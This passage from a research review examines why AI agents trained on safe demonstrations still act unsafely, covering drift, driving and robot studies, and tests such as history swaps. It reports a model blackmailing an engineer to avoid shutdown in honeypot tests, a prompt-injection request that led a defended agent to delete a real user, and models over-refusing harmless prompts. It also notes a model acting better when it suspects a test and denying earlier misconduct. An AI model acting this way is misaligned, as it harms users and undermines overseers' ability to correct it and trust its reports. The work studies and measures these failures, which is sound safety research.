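Here $p$ is the probability that a selection just over the limit of 25% unsafe runs would have this few unsafe runs among its labeled ones. The method certifies the selection being tested if $p$ is at most 0.1. With 30 labeled runs in the selection, for example, at most four can be unsafe. The method starts with the top-scoring 15% of runs and tries larger selections until one fails the test. The chance that it certifies a selection with too many unsafe runs is at most 10%.

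The method certified a selection on four of the fifteen tasks. It could not certify one on the other eleven, so the researchers cloned a cautious selection without a certificate. Overall, the policies stayed within budget on twelve tasks, as they did with full labels.

Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate covers the training set, not the policy. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected runs were over budget, well below the limit, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59. When they used the same scores but kept more runs, the cost fell to 15. The smaller selection may have contained too little data to learn from, but results on this task varied too much between training runs to be sure.

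They also say that PointButton2 and PointCircle2 have no safe subset to select. That can't be literally true, since every run in the fully labeled safe set was within budget. They must mean that none of the selections they tried produced a safe policy. We still need to explain why safe data didn't produce one.

The results for clips may matter most to people who curate data for language agents. Policies cloned from safe clips stayed within budget on only two tasks, even though the researchers had full labels. Haroon and Fleming think that cutting up runs breaks the multi-step maneuvers that avoid a hazard. A clip can also be harmless but lead directly to harm, such as one that shows a car speeding towards an obstacle. Moving the whole shared folder into the archive is a similar step, and a filter that removes only unsafe steps would keep it.

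### Robot arms trained on their own safe successes

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its safety rules include limits on how hard the arm may press on furniture, how far it may tilt an object it is carrying, and how far it may push other objects. Fifteen models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs.

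The researchers then tried to make one of these models, π0.5, safer. They ran it 1,600 times in simulation across ten tabletop tasks. It succeeded 1,577 times but broke a rule in 202 of those runs, almost always by moving another object more than 5 millimeters. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different selections from these runs and tested each copy on the same 200 new starting positions. They also trained copies with DPO on 607 pairs of successful runs, where each pair had one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position.

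| Training | Safe test runs |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% |
| SFT on successes, safe or not | 84.0% |
| SFT on randomly chosen safe successes | 86.0% |
| SFT on the safe successes furthest from breaking a rule | 86.5% |
| SFT on safe successes, with extra weight on two hard tasks | 88.0% |
| DPO, pairs drawn evenly | 87.5% |
| DPO, tasks drawn evenly, average of three training runs | 90.8% |

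A gain from 85% to 86% is two runs out of 200. Fan and colleagues trained each SFT version only once, and the three DPO runs in the last row ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%, so the small SFT gains could easily be noise. The choice of test mattered more, as the original model was safe in only 75.5% of runs on the same ten tasks with different starting positions and a shorter time limit.

Still, the training runs were all safe, and the model trained on a random selection of them broke a rule in 14% of its own runs. The filter may have changed the training data too little, since 87% of the successful runs were already safe. Unfamiliar states are not an obvious explanation, because the model had produced the training runs itself.

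The filtering also left few training examples of the hard tasks. In one of these, the robot has to lift a bowl off a small dish, and only 61 of the 160 attempts were safe successes. The researchers kept about half of each task's safe successes, so this task supplied about 4% of the training runs, despite making up 10% of the attempts. The original model completed the task unsafely in 15 of 20 tests, and so did the model trained on the safe successes furthest from breaking a rule. Giving the two hard tasks extra weight cut this to 8 of 20, but unsafe successes on the other hard task rose from 9 to 11. Developers who filter agents' runs for safety could create the same imbalance without noticing.

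DPO did best on average, perhaps because it trains the model on what to avoid as well as what to do. But DPO with uniformly drawn pairs did no better than the best SFT version. The stronger DPO version balanced the tasks, trained for twice as many steps and used different batches, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of the unsafe examples.

Across 18,000 runs of the wider benchmark, robots broke a safety rule in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. This is consistent with robots becoming less safe after getting into difficulty, but a hard task could cause both the failure and the violation.

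### Early driving studies

Driving researchers call fixed-history scoring "open-loop" and free-running rollouts "closed-loop". In an open-loop test, a model predicts what a human or expert driver did next in a recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, it drives the car in a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with their driving in simulation. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between error on ordinary recorded drives and success in an unfamiliar simulated town had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average.

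The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test data included drives with random steering disturbances, and to 0.77 with views from side cameras turned 30 degrees from the direction of travel. A fixed-history test can therefore predict driving much better if it covers states away from the expert's path. Surprisingly, adding side views to the training data made little difference to how well the models drove.

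*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. On recorded drives, a simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100, while a rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38. When the planners drove, the learned one scored 50 to 54 and the rule-based one scored 76 to 77.

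In one example, the learned planner predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors fed into its later predictions until it left the road. The rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human and stayed on the road. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the scoring, because the recorded-drive test penalizes any route the human did not take, even a safe one.

Dauner and colleagues also tested a version of the learned planner that had no map of its route. Giving it two seconds of the car's past motion raised its score on recorded drives from 69 to 72 but lowered its driving score from 51 to 38. Past motion helps predict what an expert will do next, but in the planner's own runs it includes the planner's errors. The effect nearly disappeared when the planner was also given the center line of its route.

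### Where the driving evidence stands

Better offline tests predict driving performance more closely, but results still depend on which models researchers compare. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on longer and harder routes. The two error measures that Codevilla and colleagues had designed to better predict driving had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that combines progress and violations. Giving more weight to errors where the model was unsure of its prediction raised the correlation to 0.69.

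Other recent tests check whether a predicted path is safe instead of how closely it matches the human's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined one such test, NAVSIM, which scores a four-second path as

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids causing collisions, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure on either reduces the whole score to zero. The other terms reward keeping enough time to avoid a collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and progress ($EP$). Across eight published driving systems, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.90 with the ranking in closed-loop driving. In a separate set of seven systems, distance from the human's path was a poor predictor (−0.36, where −1 would be perfect).

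The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it, so it barely distinguishes them. The system with the best scores on all three safety measures came fifth when driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their explanation is doubtful because the version of the driving score used in this comparison reports slow driving separately. They also suggest that small errors compound over a long route, but acknowledge that their data do not show this.

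*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found more encouraging results by comparing models of different sizes that shared the same design and training method. As training compute grew, failures in 30-second simulated drives fell along much the same kind of curve as prediction error on recorded drives. The report reasonably points out that earlier studies compared models that differed in many other ways. But it counts a drive as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so the closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation.

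Studies that varied the amount of training data found limits to how much more data helps. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that error on recorded drives fell steadily with more data, but closed-loop results did not follow the same pattern. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned policies collided and left the road less often with more training data, but improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

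These findings address a slightly different question from the one about safe demonstrations. A developer can use a correlation to predict which of two models will probably drive better, but not how often a model with a good recorded score will crash. Two scores can rise together while a large gap remains between them.

Drift is only one reason a driving model's score on recorded drives can differ from its score when it does the driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the model's own effect on the states it meets first, then adds that recorded-drive tests penalize valid alternatives, leave out other drivers' reactions, and omit details of the controller and simulator. A language agent's fixed-history score can differ from its rollout score for similar reasons, for example if a tool's replies in live use differ from those in the recordings.

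### What carries over to language agents

Of these findings, the feedback from actions to later inputs applies most directly to agents. A planner that steers slightly wrong gets its next image from the wrong place, just as the folder agent gets its next file listing from the archive it has jumbled. The comparison of two models by Codevilla and colleagues is also a warning about average scores for agents, since a single bad step among hundreds can decide whether a run does harm while hardly changing the average. Their side-camera result suggests that testers could improve their tests with little extra effort by scoring an agent on histories that contain plausible mistakes, with a judge deciding what a safe next step would be.

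The exponential growth of small steering errors is a physical effect that probably doesn't apply to agents that edit files or send email. But these agents can make larger mistakes, because one command can affect thousands of files.

Prior knowledge should also help language agents. A small steering network has only what it learned from its training drives, whereas a language model may already have learned that a file ending in "(1)" isn't always a spare copy, and it can ask someone if it is unsure. How much this helps is unclear, since the desktop agents in the earlier recovery experiment often failed to repair their own mistakes. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models took three kinds of written driving test and then drove in a simulator. Their driving performance correlated most strongly with tests of basic perception (0.66), followed by tests of understanding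 a whole scene (0.60), and least with tests of higher-level reasoning (0.42).

Access to history is another difference, and it could help or hurt. Haroon and Fleming describe a corridor where a robot chooses between a safe and a risky action at each step. One in five demonstrators always chooses safely, and the others do so 70% of the time. A policy that sees only its current position learns the average, which is

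$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$$

Over ten steps, about 22% of the demonstrations are completely safe, compared with only $0.76^{10}$, or 6%, of the policy's own runs. The policy does worse than its demonstrators, even though it never reaches an unfamiliar position, because it has no record of whether its earlier actions matched those of a careful demonstrator or a careless one.

A language model can read its earlier steps, so it could continue a run with the same care or carelessness those steps show. If they were careful, it could match the 22%.

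## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

An agent trained on safe demonstrations can act unsafely even if it never drifts from the demonstrated path. It may face a task unlike any in its training, or it may have learned to react to certain words instead of to the danger. It may also lack the one fact it needs to tell whether an action is harmful. A tester who only counts unsafe runs can't distinguish these causes from drift, but they need different remedies. For instance, more examples of recovery won't help an agent that never learned the safe behavior.

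### Tasks missing from the demonstrations

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behavior carries over to new tasks less well than ordinary skill does, and that training methods are only part of the reason. They focus on how much the right behavior changes from one task to the next. When an agent that has learned to tidy one team's folder has to tidy another's, the ordinary steps are almost the same, but the safe steps may differ a lot, for example because the second team keeps its current budget among its finished reports.

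They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The system's state is a list of numbers $x_t$, which changes with the controller's action $u_t$ and a disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

At each step the controller incurs a penalty of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the first term penalizes the state $x_t$ for being away from zero and the second penalizes the effort of the action $u_t$. Only the matrix $Q$ changes between tasks. For every $Q$ there is a best ordinary controller, which minimizes the expected penalty under random disturbances, and a best safe controller, which minimizes the penalty under the worst disturbances allowed. Each is a matrix $K(Q)$ that turns the state into an action.

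The Lipschitz constant of $K$ is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. If it is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so practice on one is a poor guide to the other. Under some technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}})$$

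Double bars denote the size of a matrix, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how far $A$, $B$ and $R$ have their strongest effects in the same direction. In one simulation, $\|B\|=0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\|=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, so the factor is $0.243/\|A\|$. If $\|A\|$ is 0.05, the safe constant is at least about 4.9 times the ordinary one. If $\|A\|$ is above about 0.24, the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe constant is larger, although it was consistently larger in the simulations.

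The proof shows that, with these values, the ordinary constant is at most $1.5\|A\|$, while the safe constant is at least 0.36 whatever $\|A\|$ is. When $\|A\|$ is small, disturbances die away quickly by themselves. The ordinary controller then has little to do on any task, so it can't vary much between tasks, but the safe controller still has to guard against the worst case. The theorem's largest gaps therefore come from systems where ordinary control is almost trivial, and such systems are a poor model of office work. The theorem also covers only disturbances, not forbidden states, and a high Lipschitz constant suggests poor generalization but doesn't prove it.

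The experiment with a language-model agent is more relevant here. GPT-5.2, the teacher, managed customer records through a web browser, both with and without a list of safety rules in its prompt. The rules required it, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data or before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. Slutzky and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on either the runs where the teacher had the rules or the runs where it didn't. The copies never saw the rules themselves. They were trained on 24 kinds of task, and six more were kept for testing.

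| Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5% ± 3.5 | 25.9% ± 4.1 |
| Unsafe | 15.8% ± 2.6 | 16.9% ± 2.1 |

The ranges are standard deviations over eight repetitions. The error is the share of steps at which the student's action differed from the teacher's. Slutzky and colleagues measured it on recordings of the teacher's runs, so drift cannot have caused the extra error on unseen tasks.

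But the measure is strict. An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly, so a warning in slightly different words was an error. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps where the unsafe one took 2,349, which makes about 12% of its steps extra, and most of these were presumably warnings. Suppose the safe teacher's student did as well on the other steps as the unsafe teacher's student did. It must then have got about nine in ten of the extra steps wrong on unseen tasks, compared with two in ten on seen tasks. (This is a rough estimate, because the step counts cover all 30 kinds of task.)

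The student may have left those warnings out, which would be unsafe, or worded them differently, which would be harmless. The researchers can't tell which from the error rates. They could find out by letting both students run freely and counting violations with the test environment's programs, which check a finished run against each rule.

A test with a simulated drone avoids this problem, because the drone's actions are numbers and an action close to the teacher's counts as a small error. One student learned from a teacher that flew around forbidden zones, and another from a teacher that ignored them. Both were tested on their teachers' recorded flights, so drift again played no part. On flights to unseen targets, the error was about six times as high for the safe teacher's student (145 compared with 25). On new flights to familiar targets, both students' errors were below 1.

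A fixed-history test can therefore detect this cause if it uses tasks outside the training set. If the agent acts unsafely in that test as often as in its own runs on the same tasks, drift isn't adding to the unsafe behavior. A test that used only familiar tasks would miss the problem, and drift would seem to be the explanation.

### Demonstrations without the reasons

Safe demonstrations can also teach an agent surprisingly little about situations that closely resemble them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt an agent to pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

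The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, had the model respond to them, and used a language-model judge to discard every response in which the model misbehaved. After training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, the model still misbehaved in 15% of cases. They then collected new responses with a temporary instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They filtered the responses as before and removed the instruction before training. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

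Both datasets showed only safe choices in scenarios closely resembling the test, so a shortage of safe examples doesn't explain the 15%. They differed in how the responses justified those choices. The model often ignored the temptation and carried on with its task when it didn't have the instruction, but more often explained why the unethical option was wrong when it did. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, describes the added material as deliberation about the model's values and ethics.

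Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, which is plausible, but two other things may have contributed. First, the model already resisted the bait about four times in five before any of this training, so its own filtered responses contained little new to it. The robot arm that learned from its own safe successes improved just as little. Second, the model's hidden reasoning was switched off in this training data. A model that learns to discuss ethics before it acts has more opportunity to notice a problem, which may help even if it hasn't learned any principle. Researchers could test this by making the trained model act without writing an explanation first.

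In another dataset, users facing ethical dilemmas asked for advice. It had no tool use and only 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer than the largest honeypot dataset, yet it reduced misbehavior about as much. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, misbehavior rose to 19%.

Drift can hardly explain this result. Advice in a chat doesn't show the agent the states it reaches through its own actions or how to recover from a mistake, so such data should have helped little if unfamiliar states had caused most of the misbehavior. Some of the remaining cases could still involve drift, since the averages don't show at which step the agent went wrong. To check, a tester could give the agent a safe demonstration up to the point where an unsafe action becomes tempting. An agent that hasn't learned the lesson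 will often act unsafely anyway, while an agent whose only problem is drift will not.

### Surface cues and damaged tool use

Training can tie safe behavior to details that have nothing to do with safety. In one of the honeypot tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called it Claude than when an otherwise identical scenario gave it another name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model defaults to acting like the AI characters in the fiction it was trained on.

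The presence of tools may also be a cue. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to such conversations, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools. The gain was small, but it suggests that some of the safe behavior had depended on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat.

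Cues can also produce false alarms. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) collects results on models trained to resist prompt injections. A single token associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and models rejected up to 90% of harmless prompts when reasoning appeared late in the prompt. Attacks without the usual cues got through. One planted request, presented as a routine product test, asked an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a real user. The undefended model refused, but a defended one obeyed 78% of such requests. The 78% comes from hand-picked attacks in *The Autonomy Tax*, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

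A cue triggers the failure wherever it appears, including at the first step, before the agent has made any mistakes. First-step failures are therefore good evidence against drift. For example, StruQ and SecAlign models wrote unusable first actions on harmless tasks, which nothing earlier in their runs could have caused.

A safe first action is weaker evidence, because most first actions, such as listing the files in a folder, are harmless whichever agent takes them. To use this test for safety, researchers need tasks in which the first action could do harm, such as a folder task whose instructions already include the file listing.

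Cues can also appear later in a run, such as in a tool's reply at step 7. A tester can then change only the wording and keep the history and the danger the same. If the agent keeps a file marked "do not delete" but deletes one marked "still in use", it has probably learned to react to a particular phrase rather than to the danger.

Damaged tool use can also cause drift. An agent that gets its first call wrong receives an error message, tries again, and soon has a history full of failures. To test for this, the tester can replace the first call with a correct one and let the agent continue. If the rest of the run goes well, the wrong first call caused the drift, and either better tool use or better recovery would have prevented it.

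### Facts that the agent cannot see

Li and Zhao also make a more general argument, that no amount of training can make an agent's actions safe. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognize it. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on whether the user permitted it, and the text that the agent reads doesn't contain that permission. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority that the user granted, the agent oversteps when

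$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the manager has approved the deletion in only one. The agent is equally likely to delete the file in both. Li and Zhao conclude that developers should enforce limits outside the model, with software that has access to $A$ and checks every tool call against it.

One study cited as evidence tested leading models that had no special safety training and faced no attacker. The strongest model chose the wrong tool for more than a third of requests, and models used no more authority than necessary from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests. When models went wrong, they usually used too much authority. They declined to act in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

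Although an agent can't act on information it doesn't have, this proves less than Li and Zhao claim. Missing information limits how much an agent can finish alone, but it need not make the agent unsafe, because an agent that is unsure what it may do can choose an action that is safe either way. For example, asking the manager does no harm in either of the two identical situations. Training can teach this, as it did when Plaut's agent learned to confirm a dose before changing an order.

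The text also usually reveals part of $A$. In the folder task, the manager said not to touch anything people still use, and an agent with the right tool could check who has a file open. Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody knows how much of a user's permission a model can infer.

Their explanation for the excessive authority is that models choose broad tools because they are easier to use, requiring little input, while narrow tools require details such as a folder name. This also fits poorly with the argument, because a model that can see both tools could learn to prefer the narrow one. Its preference for the broad one looks more like a bad habit than a lack of information.

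The proposed solution has the same gap. If nobody has recorded that a colleague still uses a spreadsheet, the outside software will also let the agent delete it. Li and Zhao list specifying $A$ for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. Software given only part of $A$ can still block some harmful actions, whatever state the agent is in.

To test whether an agent lacks a fact, a researcher can add the fact and change nothing else. For example, the listing can show that somebody has the spreadsheet open. If the agent no longer deletes the spreadsheet, it lacked the information, but if it still does, the deletion has another cause.

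This test matters because a demonstrated history can reveal the missing fact. If the demonstrator skipped three spreadsheets after an unrecorded talk with colleagues, the agent can infer that somebody uses them. The agent's own run contains no such hint, so it will score better on fixed histories than in free runs, even if it has made no mistake and its state is ordinary. A tester comparing the two would probably attribute the gap to drift. Adding the fact to both histories would close the gap if the hint caused it.

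### What each cause predicts

The table shows what a tester should find if only one cause were at work. "Less safe" means less safe than the demonstrations.

| Cause | Demonstrated histories, familiar tasks | Demonstrated histories, unseen tasks | After the agent's own departures | Change that should reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Safe | Safe | Less safe | A demonstrated history in place of the agent's own |
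| New tasks | Safe | Less safe | No further change | Demonstrations of those tasks |
| Reasons not learned | Less safe | Less safe | No further change | Demonstrations that explain the choice |
| Surface cues | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | No further change | Different wording |
| Missing facts | Safe if the history reveals the fact | Safe if the history reveals the fact | Less safe if the hints are gone | Adding the fact |

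Several causes often act together. For instance, unfamiliar tasks can lead to drift because an agent may make more wrong moves on them. It is then useful to ask how much of the harm each cause accounts for.

### Tracking the hazard through a run

To look for drift, a tester can record at every step which runs are still free of harm and which of those have already left the demonstrated path. The tester then calculates the hazard, meaning the share of these runs that first cause harm at that step, separately for runs that have left the path and runs that haven't. If drift is the cause, the hazard should be higher among runs that have left the path than among others at the same step. If it rises equally in both groups at later steps, the length of the history or the danger of those steps is a likelier cause.

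Hard tasks can produce the same difference between the groups. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent departs from the path in 10% of runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. Its hazard is 1% per step on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones, whether or not it has departed. At the first step after the departures, the hazard in the two groups is

$$\text{departed: } \frac{0.1\times1\%+0.6\times6\%}{0.1+0.6}=5.3\% \qquad \text{not departed: } \frac{0.9\times1\%+0.4\times6\%}{0.9+0.4}=2.5\%$$

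The hazard seems to double after a departure, although departures have no effect in this example. The tester has to compare runs of the same task to avoid this error.

Averaging over different tasks can also hide a rising hazard. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant hazard of 10% per step and the other half carry none. The average starts at 5%, but runs on the dangerous tasks drop out of the count once they do harm, so by step 11 the average has fallen to 2.6% even though no run has become safer. This decline could hide a real increase on the dangerous tasks.

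### Swapping the history

A history swap controls for task difficulty more directly, because it keeps the decision the same and changes only the steps leading to it. The researcher finds a point in the agent's own run where the agent could do harm, and replaces the earlier steps with a demonstrator's steps that lead to the same decision. The agent then makes that decision many times from each history.

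*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), an early experiment on ordinary text, used much the same method. A language model continued 100-token passages of real text, text written by the model, text with its words shuffled, or completely random text. Even after the distorted passages, the model wrote text of reasonable quality. This is evidence against the idea that errors must keep accumulating, though returning to coherent text is much easier than restoring a deleted file.

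When a researcher swaps an agent's history for another, the environment has to be consistent with both. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a history that hides an error still present in the environment can make an agent do worse. The swap best isolates the effect of the history when the agent's mistakes changed nothing, for example when it only opened the wrong folders and repeated some failed commands. If the agent did change files, the researcher has to swap the history and the environment together, and the result measures their joint effect.

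The numbers in the next table are invented. The agent has to choose which of two similar files to delete, and a colleague still uses one of them. The researcher repeats the choice 300 times under each condition.

| Tasks | History before the decision | Wrong deletions in 300 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Demonstrator's | 0 | up to 1.0% |
| Familiar | Agent's own, without a departure | 3 (1%) | 0.3–2.9% |
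| Familiar | Agent's own, after a departure | 24 (8%) | 5.4–11.6% |
| Unseen | Demonstrator's | 18 (6%) | 3.8–9.3% |
| Unseen | Agent's own, after a departure | 45 (15%) | 11.4–19.5% |

On familiar tasks, a departure raises wrong deletions from about 1% to 8%, a difference too large to be chance. On unseen tasks, the agent makes the wrong choice in 6% of cases even with the demonstrator's history, so drift can't explain those errors. When the agent has its own history instead, the error rate rises by another 9 percentage points, give or take 5. A developer who fixed only drift, or only the errors that occur without it, would therefore still have an unsafe agent on unseen tasks.

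An agent that makes no wrong deletions in 300 runs may still have some risk of making one. If the true probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is 1%, so the experiment can't rule out a risk of about 1%. The researcher would need about 3,000 runs to lower that limit to 0.1%.

An agent with a constant 1% chance of causing harm at each step will cause harm in 18% of 20-step runs. So an agent that makes no unsafe choice in 300 fixed-history tests but causes harm in 15% of 20-step rollouts may have had the same risk per step in both settings.

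Repeated runs of the same task also give less information than the same number of independent runs. The 300 runs might consist of ten attempts at each of thirty tasks. If all ten attempts at a task always ended the same way, the experiment would be equivalent to only 30 runs, and a count of zero would be consistent with a risk of up to 9.5%. Adding more tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones.

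### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, proposed a formula that compares the two kinds of history over a whole run. Researchers in text generation call the mismatch between training histories and a model's own output exposure bias. Let $\epsilon(l)$ be the model's average error per step over the first $l$ steps when it continues from correct histories, and let $R(l)$ be its total error over $l$ steps when it continues from its own. The excess accumulated error is

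$$\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

If errors don't accumulate, their total is $l\,\epsilon(l)$ and the excess is zero. *MiniLLM* (2023) attributes the whole excess to the lower quality of the histories the model generates.

Arora and colleagues measured the excess for GPT-2, an early language model, on passages of up to 512 tokens. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token and 39% when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Because the excess depended on how the model chose tokens, a tester should let an agent choose its actions as it would in use. The total error grew faster than the length of the text but stayed far below the worst case in the theory of behavior cloning, which is 512 times the minimum.

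For safety, testers can count unsafe choices instead of prediction errors. In an invented example, an agent makes 0.10 unsafe choices per 20-step run on demonstrated histories and 0.25 on its own histories, an excess of 150%. Both figures cover the same steps of the same tasks, so risky late steps raise both. But the percentage is undefined if the agent makes no unsafe choices on demonstrated histories, and very unstable if it makes only a few. The difference, here 0.15 unsafe choices per run, is safer to report.

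The excess can also be negative. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate large ones, interprets a negative value as a sign that exposure bias persists, because the small model still matches the large one less well on the large model's text than on its own. That reading makes sense when the aim is to match a teacher, but a negative excess of unsafe choices would mean that an agent is safer on its own histories than on the demonstrator's.

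The formula does not explain why the agent does worse on its own histories. The missing hints about which files people use would increase the excess just as drift does. The formula also requires somebody to decide what a safe next step would be after a messy history. Arora and colleagues used a second version of GPT-2 as their reference, but an agent tester would need a judge. If the judge makes more mistakes on messy histories than on clean ones, those mistakes will affect the excess.

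### Models that react to a pasted history

A history swap assumes that an agent reads a demonstrator's steps as if they were its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognize text that someone else inserted into their earlier output. They chose harmless questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers independent or big-budget games, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own.

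A model can also react to a changed history without recognizing the change. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the insertion in 28% of cases. So asking an agent whether it wrote the history is not enough to show that the swap had no side effects. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that somebody had changed it.

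After continuing runs that began with serious misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having taken the earlier steps in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable misconduct by the model itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny its own steps. The model distinguished its own programming runs from other models' fairly well, but did little better than chance on ordinary chats. Other models were more likely to claim successful programming runs as their own, and hidden formatting tags made some of the inserted messages identifiable.

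*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to produce it in the assistant's turns.

This could bias a history swap in either direction. A less certain agent picks unlikely actions more often. If these include the unsafe ones, the agent will act less safely after a demonstrator's history than after an equally clean history of its own, and the effect of drift will seem too small. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the study behind the honeypot tests, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the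 situation was real. If a pasted history makes the model suspect a test, the effect of drift will seem too large.

The second row of the invented table is a control for both problems. The agent wrote that history itself but stayed on the demonstrated path. The count of 3 is within sampling error of the 0 for the demonstrator's history, so authorship makes no large difference in that example. Comparing the agent's own histories with and without a departure avoids the question of authorship. Researchers who need a demonstrator's history should at least match the format of the tool calls. They can also have another model rewrite the text in the agent's style, since Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that imitating a model's own responses made insertions harder to detect.

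### Developers' replays of real conversations

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a large-scale comparison of pre-written histories with real use. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it continue recorded conversations with earlier models and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI later checks how well this count predicted the model's behavior in actual use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a forum post on the method, reports results for GPT-5.4. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A history that the new model didn't write can therefore help predict its behavior, at least in conversation.

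These histories differ from safe demonstrations because they come from real use and nobody has filtered out the awkward situations. That may be partly why they predict so well, just as the turned side-camera views improved offline tests of driving models. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself.

The post describes tool use by agents as the hardest case, since realistic behavior depends on files, network services and the results of earlier tool calls. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with publicly available conversations, the predictions were surprisingly accurate overall but worst for technical and agentic misbehavior. To measure how much of this error comes from the agent's own actions, a developer could replay only the first few steps of a recorded run and let the new model finish the run in a copy of the environment. The developer could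 then compare the model's unsafe actions with those it chose when each step started from the recording.

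## Whether training on the agent's own states restores safety

A history swap looks for drift in a finished agent. Further training offers another test. If an agent acts unsafely because the demonstrations never covered the states it reaches, then good labels at those states should reduce harm more than the same number of extra labels at demonstrated states. (A label here is the action that an expert would take next.)

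Extra demonstrations can also reduce harm, by making departures from the path rarer. In the two-state example with no way back, 46.8% of runs do harm. If more demonstrations halved both the hazard on the path and the chance of leaving it, 28.0% of runs would do harm. Labels at the agent's own states can instead reduce the 5% hazard off the path. Halving that hazard would leave 33.3% of runs harmful, and lowering it to the on-path level of 0.1% would leave 4.9%.

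So labels off the path help more only if each one improves the agent more than a label on the path does. That seems likely, though not certain, for an agent trained on thousands of clean runs and no messy ones.

### How DAgger works

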